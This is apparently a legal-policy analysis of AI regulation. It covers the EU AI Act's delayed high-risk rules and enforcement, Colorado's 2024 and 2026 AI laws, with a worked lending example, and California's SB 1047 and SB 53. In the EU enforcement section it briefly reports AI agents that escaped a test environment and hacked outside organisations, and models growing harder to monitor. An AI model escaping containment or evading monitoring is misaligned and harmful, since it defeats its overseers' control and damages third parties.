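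Another reply is that the Act was meant to supplement other laws. According to its ninth recital, existing rights and remedies continue to apply in full, including those in data-protection, employment and consumer law, and the Act's rules on documentation and record-keeping should make them more effective. For instance, an employer's logs could show a court how the software had treated other applicants. The shortfall is smaller when those laws are counted alongside the Act's own remedies, but applicants would still depend on someone else to obtain the technical file.

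The EU's limited powers explain why it wrote a market law, but not everything the law leaves out. The Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, also rests on Article 114, and it gives users a right to seek compensation. Legislators could have done the same for AI, and they could also have required outside assessment of hiring software. According to a recital, they limited outside assessment, at least at first, because professional certifiers had experience with product safety and the risks here were different. If lack of expertise is the reason, the Commission should extend outside assessment as certifiers learn more. Article 43 allows this without a new law, after the Commission considers how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough qualified assessors.

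## The EU AI Act's postponement and its enforcement so far

The AI Act's high-risk rules depend on technical standards that did not exist when legislators adopted the Act in 2024. The Act still required makers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to comply from 2 August 2026, but in the last week of July an amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI moved that date to December 2027.

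### The missing standards

In May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. It wanted them by the end of April 2025, which would have given companies about 15 months to apply them.

On 10 July 2026, three weeks before the duties were due to start, the standards bodies had not published any of the standards. National members had approved one, on quality management, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). Four drafts, on terminology, risk management, cybersecurity and logging, were still out for public comment. A draft on computer vision was waiting for another vote. The drafts on bias and data quality had gone to the Commission, and Danish Standards expected public consultation on them to begin in September.

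A maker of CV-screening software probably needs the bias standard most, and it was among the furthest behind. Even after a standard is published, the Commission has to accept it before the legal presumption applies.

Companies could have complied without the standards, because they may show compliance in other ways. But a company that did so in August 2026 would have had to guess what an authority would later accept, and might have had to redo the work once the standards appeared. The Commission could have adopted common specifications as a substitute, but those were late too.

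### The missing authorities

Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to name a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the outside bodies that assess some products. A week before the deadline, most member states were behind schedule, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025). The European Commission publishes a list of national contact points for the Act on its page *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. In March 2026, the list included 8 of the 27 member states (Marcelin, *Enforcement of the AI Act*, 2026). In April, it still had no entry for France or Germany, and three of the eight entries were awaiting a final national decision.

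According to the tracking site artificialintelligenceact.eu, nine countries had named both authorities by 17 June 2026, another 12 had named one or had announced plans, and six had named neither. By contrast, CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* reports that every member state sent the Commission its list. The difference may be partly because a government can notify the Commission of an authority before national law gives that authority any powers. CMS mentions that Germany's choice of main authority was still in a draft law.

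A Danish government bill on supervising the Act lapsed when the country held an election in March 2026. When the Act's transparency rules took effect in August, the ministry was still working out who would supervise them, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). The chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council, Johan Busse, said that someone who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. The government was putting off its bill until the next parliamentary year, and the business federation Dansk Industri objected that companies could not put off compliance in the same way.

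The Commission may open infringement proceedings against a country that fails to name an authority.

### What the amendment changed

The Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025. Parliament approved the negotiated text on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June. The final text changed these dates:

| Duty | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
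| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems on sale before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one national "sandbox" for testing AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

The amendment also added two bans, one on realistic sexual images made without consent and one on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026. The Commission's proposal had contained neither ban, and legislators added them after the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people at users' request in the winter of 2025–26.

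A user breaks these bans only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. The European Parliament and Council explain in a recital that the safeguards expected from makers of general image software are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the abuse or make it sufficiently unlikely. The law firm Cooley points out that the ban has no exemption for systems already on the market.

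Legislators weakened the duty on AI literacy but did not abolish it. The new article softens the verb and adds that companies need not guarantee any individual's level of literacy. The final text also requires the Commission and member states to help. The duty still binds companies, although Cooley describes it as shifting to those authorities.

The Commission wanted to stop requiring providers to register when they decide their own systems are exempt from the high-risk rules. According to Cooley, legislators kept the requirement and only shortened the registration form.

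Legislators also tightened the Commission's plan to let more companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias. They restored the condition that the processing be strictly necessary, and a company must record why other data would not have worked. One recital gives the example of software that scores applications for public permits, where bias could shut some groups out of a public service.

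Other changes permanently reduce what the Act covers directly. Most of its high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, but the Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

### The reasons and the timetable

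The official reasons for the delay, given in the amendment's recitals, are that standards and guidance were late and that national authorities were set up late. The recitals describe the other changes as simplification and state that the amendment does not reduce the protection the Act is meant to provide.

The first reason is well founded, since companies had no published standard to follow in July 2026. The second is weaker, because legislators let the duties to disclose chatbots and label deepfakes start on time although Denmark had nobody to supervise them. The original bans had also started in February 2025, six months before governments had to name authorities. The governments whose lateness was one of the reasons for the delay were among those that approved it in the Council.

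If readiness were the only concern, the duties could have started whenever the standards were ready. The Commission had proposed that stand-alone systems comply six months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. The final text keeps only the final deadline. This gives companies certainty, but the duties will not start sooner if the standards arrive early, and they will start even if the standards are late again. Some guidance is already on its way. In November 2026 the Commission published a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, more than a year before anyone has to carry one out, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

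In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause covering both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one for high-risk systems. The companies got a delay of 12 or 16 months for those systems and no delay for general-purpose models.

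The standards were already overdue when the Commission first refused a delay, so their lateness alone does not explain why it changed its mind. Concern about Europe's competitiveness probably also influenced the decision. The New York Times interviewed more than 20 people about AI regulation in several places and reported that such fears had slowed the Act's implementation, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

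In November 2025, before the proposal was public, 127 civil society organisations warned that the wider package, which also included changes to data-protection law, would be the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. That description fits the AI amendment poorly in some respects, because legislators kept registration, restored the strict limit on using sensitive data and added two bans.

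But the groups had good reason to worry about the delay. Despite the claim that the amendment does not reduce protection, it does so for people whom high-risk systems will assess before December 2027. Some of that protection could be lost for much longer, because the exemption for systems already on the market covers a whole type and model. If a company sells one copy of a CV-screening tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same tool to new employers without meeting the high-risk requirements. Under the original timetable, a tool launched that month would have had to comply immediately.

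It is hard to predict how many products will benefit. Companies update software often, and a significant redesign would end the exemption. They also now have a reason to launch before the deadline and keep later changes small. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030.

### Enforcement of the bans

The Act's original bans cover practices such as social scoring, building facial-recognition databases by scraping photos from the internet, and recognising workers' emotions. They have applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules on fines took effect only that August. By early December 2026, no fine under these bans seems to have made international news, though authorities or courts in the EU's 27 countries may still have dealt with cases that attracted little attention.

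Even a complete absence of fines would not prove that the bans had failed, because some companies may have withdrawn products or never launched them. But national authorities are the main enforcers, and for much of this period many countries had none with clear powers. On 18 November 2026, member states compared their experience with prohibited practices at a meeting of the AI Board, where their representatives coordinate. Uuk's account of the meeting mentions no specific cases.

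The new bans on sexual content had a more visible start. On the day they took effect, the Commission sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. It sent them under the Digital Services Act rather than the AI Act, as the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* explains. This was practical because most people find the apps through stores and search engines, and the Commission can question those companies directly. However, the requests only concern distribution and do not penalise the people who make the apps.

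Under the AI Act, national authorities share enforcement of the new bans with the European Commission's AI Office. People can also enforce the bans directly in court, according to the Commission. The Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* accepts reports about systems that the AI Office supervises. The Office may pass complaints about other systems to a national authority if the complainant agrees. Someone whose classmate used a small developer's app against her would probably need a national authority, so her chances of getting the ban enforced may depend on where she lives.

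The Commission's guidelines on the new bans are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027, so companies have to obey the bans before they have final guidance. Legislators considered the same problem serious enough to postpone the high-risk duties.

### Enforcement against model developers

The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models. Its powers to do so took effect on 2 August 2026, when the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The amendment states that the AI Office should have adequate money and enough permanent experts, but only in a recital and subject to the EU's normal budget procedure.

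The Commission apparently started by writing to more than 30 AI companies on 1 September to ask about safety, security and copyright, according to a trade news site article, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). By October, it was also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

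The best-known incident exposed a possible gap in the Act. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to guard against losing control of them, but it generally exempts testing before a model's release. If the exemption covers this test, a developer could obey the Act and still cause the kind of harm those rules are meant to prevent.

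In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The requests do not mean that the Commission has found that anyone broke the law.

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had already complained that enforcement fell short of what he wanted. In an open letter, The Future Society and two other groups urged EU leaders to follow the questions with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. The signatories also wanted the EU to be able to check what developers report about their own models, because the strictest duties depend on those reports.

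## Colorado's duty of care and the law that replaced it

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which never took effect, would have required companies that made or used AI for important decisions about people to take reasonable care to protect those people from discrimination. New York City's audit law has no such duty. The Act's text still shows what full compliance would have involved, and its replacement shows which parts legislators were willing to keep.

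### The governor's reservations

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) has no purpose clause. Its title mentions only "consumer protections in interactions with artificial intelligence systems", but the headings of its two main sections, one for developers and one for deployers, refer to a "duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination". The definition of algorithmic discrimination names 12 characteristics, including race, sex, age, disability and limited proficiency in English, and adds any others that state or federal law protects.

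The House passed the bill 41 to 22 and the Senate passed it 28 to 7, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May 2024 and sent legislators a letter about his doubts. He said he appreciated the sponsors' interest in preventing discrimination (The Colorado Sun, 2024). But he wrote that the law created a "complex compliance regime" and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect (Pluribus News, *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*). He wanted industry leaders and others to help adjust the provisions so that they would not hold back new technology in Colorado (Bloomberg Government, *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes*, 2024).

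Polis also objected that the law regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent, whereas discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct. He was only partly right about those laws, because American employment and housing law also prohibits some practices that have a disparate impact, even if nobody meant to discriminate.

### What reasonable care involved

The duty applied to high-risk systems, meaning AI that made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in one. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted the decision and could alter the outcome, which is a lower threshold than the phrase suggests. Consequential decisions could concern education, jobs, loans, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

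Reasonable care is an old standard from negligence law. A court asks what a sensible person in the same position would have done. Colorado required companies to protect people only from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination, so they did not have to guarantee that their software would never discriminate.

The Act also gave deployers a list of more definite tasks:

- run a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology
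- complete an impact assessment every year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification
- review each system every year to ensure that it was not causing algorithmic discrimination
- publish a summary of the systems in use and how the company managed their risks
- tell people about the system before a decision, and explain the decision if it went against them
- report algorithmic discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering it

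A deployer that completed these tasks, and followed any rules the attorney general added, earned a rebuttable presumption. In a lawsuit by the attorney general, the court would assume that the deployer had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. The drafting was slightly circular, because a deployer had to comply with the whole section to earn the presumption, and the section included the duty of care itself. A court would probably have required only the listed tasks, since the presumption would otherwise have been useless.

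The impact assessment had to cover the system's purpose, data, outputs and monitoring. The deployer also had to analyse any known or foreseeable risks of discrimination and describe what it had done about them. The Act set no metric or passing level, and a company could write the assessment itself. The attorney general could demand to see the document, but the public could not get it through an open-records request. New York's law, by contrast, requires employers to publish the figures but not to act on them.

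Developers had a similar duty of care, limited to the intended and contracted uses of their products. They had to give deployers enough information to complete the assessments, including how they had tested for discrimination. They also had to warn the attorney general and known deployers within 90 days of learning that a system had probably caused discrimination.

Some organisations had lighter duties or none. A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the risk programme, the assessment and the public summary if it met certain conditions, such as not training the system on its own data. Banks and credit unions counted as compliant if financial regulators examined them under equivalent rules that required regular audits for discrimination and action to reduce it. Insurers covered by Colorado's separate law on insurance algorithms also counted as compliant.

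Only the attorney general could enforce the Act. A company that was sued could defend itself by showing that it had found and fixed a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and that it otherwise followed a recognised risk framework.

### A lender with complete files

Suppose an online company that is not a bank makes home loans in Colorado, and none of the exemptions applies. Its software approves 600 of 1,000 white applicants (60%) and 210 of 500 Black applicants (42%), an impact ratio of 0.7. One cause is that the software gives heavy weight to how long applicants have lived at their current address. Without that factor, the software would predict defaults equally well, approve 54% of Black applicants, and still approve 60% of white applicants.

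The lender has kept complete files, followed the national framework in its risk programme, and sent every notice. Its yearly assessment and review relied on the vendor's tests, which pooled applications from several lenders and found no problem. Nobody compared the lender's own approval rates or asked whether a fairer version existed.

If the attorney general sued under the 2024 Act, the ratio of 0.7 would not by itself be a violation. The court would have to decide whether the lender had taken reasonable care, and would start by presuming that it had. The attorney general could argue that a careful lender would have checked its own results. Larger mortgage lenders already have to report their decisions by race to the federal government, so the check would have been easy. The lender would reply that it had done everything on the list and had reasonably trusted the vendor. Either side might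 win. The rejected applicants could not sue under the Act.

The applicants could sue under the federal Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. In 2015 the US Supreme Court confirmed that people can bring disparate-impact claims under that law. The applicants would first have to show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The lender would then have to show that the practice serves a valid purpose. If it does, the applicants could still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same purpose. The software without the address factor would be strong evidence for them.

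The lender's careful paperwork would not be a defence to that claim, because the court would examine the practice and not the lender's efforts to avoid the problem. The Colorado presumption would not help either, because it applied only in cases the attorney general brought under the Act. The lender's files might even help the applicants, who could ask for them during the lawsuit.

The Act would have made its main contribution earlier, by requiring the lender to look for discrimination every year, whether or not anybody complained, and by giving the attorney general access to the results.

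### Too weak and too broad

One criticism of the Act was that its paperwork could shield discrimination, a shortfall that comes from substitution. In the example, the lender did the listed tasks and still used software with an unnecessary disparate impact. The Act did not specify how to carry out the yearly review, so the lender could choose a test that missed the problem. Because only the attorney general could enforce the Act, the presumption would have been available in every case under it.

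The attorney general could rebut the presumption, so the criticism is less convincing if it treats the presumption as immunity. The tasks also went beyond filing documents. A company that discovered discrimination and hid it would have broken the reporting rule and lost the presumption. Applicants kept all their rights under other laws.

Business groups argued that the Act covered too much. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Polis to veto the bill, writing that it could harm "important and useful existing uses" of AI. The Chamber also complained that, before the bill was introduced, nobody had comprehensively studied where existing law fell short. An output only had to assist a decision and be capable of changing it, so a program that sorted scholarship applications for a committee could be high-risk even if it had never treated anyone unfairly. The school would then have to run a risk programme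 and complete a yearly assessment.

Supporters could reply that a company cannot know which systems discriminate until it checks them. The Act also excluded calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers and other common tools, although most of these exclusions did not apply if the tool was a substantial factor in a consequential decision. The cost of complying is a serious objection, but it is different from overreach, because the duties mostly stayed close to the aim of preventing discrimination.

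The Act's disclosure rule does look like overreach if the Act's aim was to prevent discrimination. Companies had to tell consumers when they were interacting with an AI system, unless this was obvious, even if the system made no consequential decisions, such as a shop's chatbot that recommended shoes. The rule does fit the bill's title, which refers to consumer protection in interactions with AI.

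### How the law ended

The Act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, which gave legislators almost two years to revise it. A revision bill, SB 25-318, failed in May 2025. At a special session that August, legislators could not agree on a substitute and passed a bill that only moved the start date to 30 June 2026. In a later addition to *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law*, Werner (2024) wrote that the Act otherwise remained largely intact.

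In April 2026 xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, sued to block the law, arguing among other things that it violated the company's freedom of speech. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, as part of a wider federal campaign against state AI laws, and argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

The guarantee limits how far governments can treat people differently because of race or sex. The argument against Colorado was that a company might adjust its decisions by race to avoid liability for a disparate impact. The Act's definition of algorithmic discrimination also exempted systems used solely to expand a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". In the Justice Department's view, the state was forcing companies to avoid some racial disparities while permitting them to favour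 some groups.

Colorado could have pointed out that the Act covered only "unlawful" impact, a concept already found in other laws, and did not require quotas. The lender in the example could reduce its disparity by dropping the address factor for everyone, without looking at any applicant's race. The exception for diversity would have been harder to defend, because a company might rely on it to treat applicants differently by race.

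No court decided these questions before the repeal. On 27 April 2026, a federal court blocked enforcement while the case was pending. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, calls the order a temporary restraining order, though others describe it as a stay. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce the Act that summer. Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May.

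The lawsuit put pressure on legislators, but it does not explain why they wanted a new law. CBS News reported that they had been working on revisions since 2024. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, was a main sponsor of both the original Act and its replacement.

### The old and new duties compared

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces "high-risk artificial intelligence systems" with "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision. It no longer mentions algorithmic discrimination. The main differences are these:

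| | 2024 Act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care against known or foreseeable risks | No separate duty |
| Risk programme, impact assessment and yearly review | Required of most deployers | Not required |
| Discrimination that a company discovers | Report within 90 days | No duty to report |
| Notice before a decision | Direct to the person where possible, with a description of the system | A prominent public notice or link is enough |
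| Explanation of an adverse decision | Principal reasons, the system's contribution, and the type and source of data | The decision and the software's role, within 30 days, with types and sources of data on request |
| Correction | Incorrect personal data | Incorrect personal data, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | If technically feasible, unless an appeal would be against the person's interest | "To the extent commercially reasonable" |
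| Small deployers | No programme, assessment or public summary if they met the conditions | No general exemption |
| Banks | Exempt if examined under equivalent rules | No exemption, but a federal credit notice can count |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, often after 60 days to fix the violation |

The 2024 Act required notice, explanations, correction and appeals. Legislators mostly kept these requirements, with weaker wording in several places, and removed the ones that made companies look for discrimination. The law firm Davis Polk describes the new law as omitting many of the most controversial parts of the old one and focusing on transparency, though the old law already required transparency too.

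The replacement law added a requirement that companies keep records for at least three years. It also protects people outside Colorado when a company assesses them for an opportunity in the state, while the old Act covered only residents. Finally, it added a definition of "meaningful human review" that requires the reviewer to have training, consider the available primary evidence, have authority to override the decision, and not simply default to the software's output.

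The new law ended some exemptions and expanded others. A ten-person company that screens job applicants with covered software now has the same duties as a large one, though those duties are lighter than before. Hospitals and other organisations under the federal health-privacy law are largely exempt, except when they make employment decisions, but they have some separate duties to inform patients. Decisions about legal services are no longer covered. The law also makes special arrangements for insurers, creditors, schools and medical devices (Holland & Knight, 2026).

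The new law's liability section could help people who sue for discrimination. It confirms that both developers and deployers can be liable under the state's existing discrimination laws and requires courts to divide fault between them. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the software as the developer intended or agreed. Contracts between the two cannot make one pay for the other's discriminatory acts. If the lender's vendor knew that the address factor was unnecessary, this section would stop the vendor from passing the whole cost to the lender by contract.

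For the law's first three years, the attorney general must generally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if he thinks the company can fix it. Companies that break the law knowingly or repeatedly have no right to this period. From 2028 the attorney general must report each year how many cases he brought and how many of these 60-day periods he offered. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

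### What an explanation or human review can correct

To get most of the new law's protection, a person who receives a bad decision has to read the explanation, recognise that something is wrong and ask for a correction or a review. This works best when the problem is a mistake in the information about her.

An early draft of the attorney general's rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), gives the example of a tenant whose property company uses software that recommends against renewing her lease because of past violations of her rental agreement. She requests her data and sees that it leaves out the results of investigations that had cleared her. Running the software again would not help, because it would still lack those results. Under the draft, a reviewer would have to consider her evidence.

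The draft would let companies refuse a review that was not commercially reasonable, but only if they proved this with specific evidence. Relevant factors would include the company's size, the cost of the review and how much harm the decision did. If the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic human need, such as housing, the draft would presume that a review was reasonable.

Explanations can also expose a bad reason. In another example from the draft, an employer rejects an applicant after its software infers her socioeconomic status from her employment history and location. The employer would have to disclose that inference. If she knew that her location had counted against her, she might suspect racial discrimination and speak to a lawyer. The statute requires only a description of the decision and the software's role, so the draft would restore something close to the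 "principal reasons" in the 2024 Act. Under the draft, a company would also break the law if it could not explain how its software had influenced a decision.

These rights do less to address a pattern across many people. Suppose the lender in the earlier example rejects a Black applicant who has lived at her address for eight months, and correctly explains that she has not lived there long. She cannot correct the data because it is accurate, and the law does not let her correct the score. A reviewer might approve her loan based on her pay and savings, but the lender would still use the factor for other applicants. Neither the explanation nor the review would reveal that the lender approves Black applicants at 0.7 times the rate for white applicants. Federal law already requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, so the explanation would add little for her.

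Human review also depends on the reviewer being willing to disagree with a computer. In 2022 the researcher Ben Green examined policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the required oversight, and that the policies can make flawed software look acceptable. To reduce this problem, the reviewer under the Colorado draft should, where feasible, be someone who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did. Managers could not steer the result, and the reviewer could not use automated decision software in the review.

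But the draft also permits narrow reviews. In one of its examples, a shop rejects a customer for a store credit card. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was below the minimum, and can then confirm the decision without examining other evidence. If the minimum were discriminatory, this review would not detect that.

### Whether the new law fits its aims better

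Legislators promised less in the 2026 law than in the old one. Its title mentions only "the use of automated decision-making technology in consequential decisions". The law has no general statement of purpose, but in the section on disclosures, legislators said they wanted people to receive "meaningful and understandable information" about such decisions. On the Colorado Attorney General's website, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* similarly presents the 2024 Act as protection from algorithmic discrimination, and the new law as a set of requirements and rights concerning automated decisions.

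If the aim is to inform people and let them challenge mistakes, the duties fit it fairly well. A company that complied fully would tell people that it used software, what part the software played and how to contest the outcome. The duties have limits, but they still serve the aim. A company can withhold trade secrets and refuse a human review that would not be commercially reasonable, and it need only pass on information about the software that the developer supplied.

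The new law falls further short of the 2024 aim than the law it replaced. The lender could obey every part of it without ever checking for a disparity. The gap between aim and duty narrowed mainly because legislators gave up the larger promise. People are now less likely to believe, wrongly, that the law stops biased software, but this does not help the lender's rejected applicants, who have to rely on older discrimination laws and the new section on liability.

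The repeal removed only possible future protection. A strict reading of reasonable care would have made many companies test their results and change their software. Under a lenient reading, companies might have written many private assessments and changed very little.

### The dispute over "materially influence"

The new law applies only if software materially influences a decision, meaning its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The legislature let the attorney general clarify this by rule. In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) requested public comment on two possible standards.

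Under Standard 1, an output falls outside the law only if its effect was trifling, trivial or incidental, so the law can cover it even if other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, an output can fall outside the law if other information played a significantly larger role.

Both standards presume that software materially influences a decision if it produces something like a score or ranking about a person, the decision-maker sees that output or receives data screened with it, and the outcome is consistent with it. The standards differ most in how the company can rebut this presumption.

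Suppose a loan officer sees that the software recommends rejection, then reads the whole application and rejects it. Under Standard 1 the lender would have difficulty avoiding the law, because she saw the recommendation first and agreed with it. The lender would have a better case if she had recorded her own judgement before seeing the recommendation. Under Standard 2 the lender could point out that she had independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the rejection, understood the subject and had the authority to decide. If that evidence showed that the software was only a minor factor, the applicant would have no right under this law to an explanation, a correction or a human review.

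An interim draft of 6 October adopted Standard 2, according to Crenshaw's comments for the US Chamber of Commerce. This moves Colorado closer to California, where enough human involvement exempts software from the rules. New York City officials similarly used a rule to narrow a broad phrase in a statute. As in New York, the company will hold much of the evidence about how a person reached a decision. But Colorado's presumption makes the company prove that its software did not matter, whereas New York employers can decide for themselves that they are exempt.

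The Chamber supported choosing Standard 2 but wanted the department to drop the test of whether the outcome matched the output. It argued that this test confuses correlation with causation, because an expert who reached the right answer independently would often agree with accurate software. Better software would therefore trigger the presumption more often. The logic is sound, but the presumption is only a starting assumption. The company knows how it made the decision and can produce the evidence, while an applicant usually cannot.

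The Chamber also opposed several disclosure rules. The interim draft would make companies name the sources of a person's data, including particular data brokers and schools, but the Chamber preferred broad categories. The draft would also let people see their final scores, which the Chamber argued could help them defeat fraud checks. It wanted companies to have at least a year to comply after the final rules were published. Business groups from technology, banking and other industries made similar complaints about the timetable and possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

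Consumer groups wanted stricter rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay had already submitted EPIC's *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026) in July. They filed further comments in October, and a lawyer for EPIC testified at the public hearing on 26 October.

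The attorney general must adopt rules on explanations and consumer rights by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. The statute doesn't make the effective date conditional on those rules being finished, although Davis Polk describes it that way. If the final rules appear in late December, companies will have only days to study them.

The xAI case could still affect that date. On 8 October, Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the litigation was continuing and enforcement was still suspended. In an article of 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan nevertheless treated 1 January as the compliance deadline. The repeal removed the duty of care and the exception for diversity, so much less of the law is now open to an equal-protection challenge. A free-speech challenge could continue in some form, because the new law still requires companies to give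 people notices and explanations.

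## California's frontier bills: from liability for catastrophe to published safety plans

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have applied Colorado's standard of reasonable care to much larger harms, such as an AI model helping someone build a biological weapon. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which had the same sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, but relies on published safety plans instead.

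### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) opens with findings that AI without proper human controls could create new threats to public safety, including weapons of mass destruction. The rest of the bill concerns "critical harms", which are:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
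- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable gravity

The bill covered a newly trained model only if its training took more than 10^26 calculations (a hundred trillion trillion) and cost more than $100 million. It also covered some expensive modifications of such models.

Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse and be able to shut it down promptly. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The developer also had to write a safety protocol with objective requirements, detailed enough for an outsider to check whether they had been followed.

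Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to prevent such harms. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the developer would have had to publish the report with sensitive parts removed. A senior officer would also have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance.

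The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation without waiting for a disaster. Fines on developers would generally have required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For a model with $200 million of computing costs, the maximum fines would have been $20 million and then $60 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages.

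A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. None of these would have been conclusive. Unlike Colorado's law, the bill did not give developers a legal presumption of reasonable care for completing a list of tasks.

The main difficulty was the word "unreasonable". Courts have long experience judging careless drivers, but nobody had established how much risk of a biological attack a software company may reasonably run. A developer could have looked to federal guidance and to its competitors' practices, but it would have had to act before knowing what a court would accept. *More on SB 53*, a blog post by a critic of the bill, overstates this problem when it calls the bill's rules on conduct "vague and impossible to comply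 with".

### The reasons for the veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) did not dispute the bill's aim. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wanted developers to adopt safety protocols.

His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. This could give the public a "false sense of security", he wrote, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Some evidence supports this. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, describes how researchers in 2022 altered a program for designing medicines so that it sought toxic molecules instead. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical weapons. The program would have fallen far below SB 1047's thresholds. State officials could have changed the computing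 threshold each year from 2027, but the bill fixed the cost threshold at $100 million, apart from inflation, so a cheaper model would have stayed outside the law however dangerous it was.

Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only large models. That is a reason to cover more models, and his veto left the large ones unregulated too. He later signed SB 53, which has the limitation he had criticised, since it uses the same computing threshold and applies most of its duties only to companies with high revenue.

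Newsom also objected that the bill ignored how people would use a model, and applied strict standards even to a large system's "most basic functions". It is true that a company whose enormous model only wrote advertisements would still have needed a protocol, an auditor and a way to shut the model down. But the objection would make more sense for a discrimination law, because discrimination happens in particular decisions about jobs or loans. A chatbot that can explain how to make a pathogen can explain it to anyone who gets past its safeguards, whatever its maker intended it for. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that a state that lets companies develop such systems unsafely cannot enforce restrictions on their users afterwards.

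In the veto message, the governor also asked for rules that were based on evidence and could keep pace with the technology. SB 1047 was fairly adaptable because officials would have updated its computing threshold and issued guidance every year, and the meaning of reasonable care would have changed as developers' practices improved. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature.

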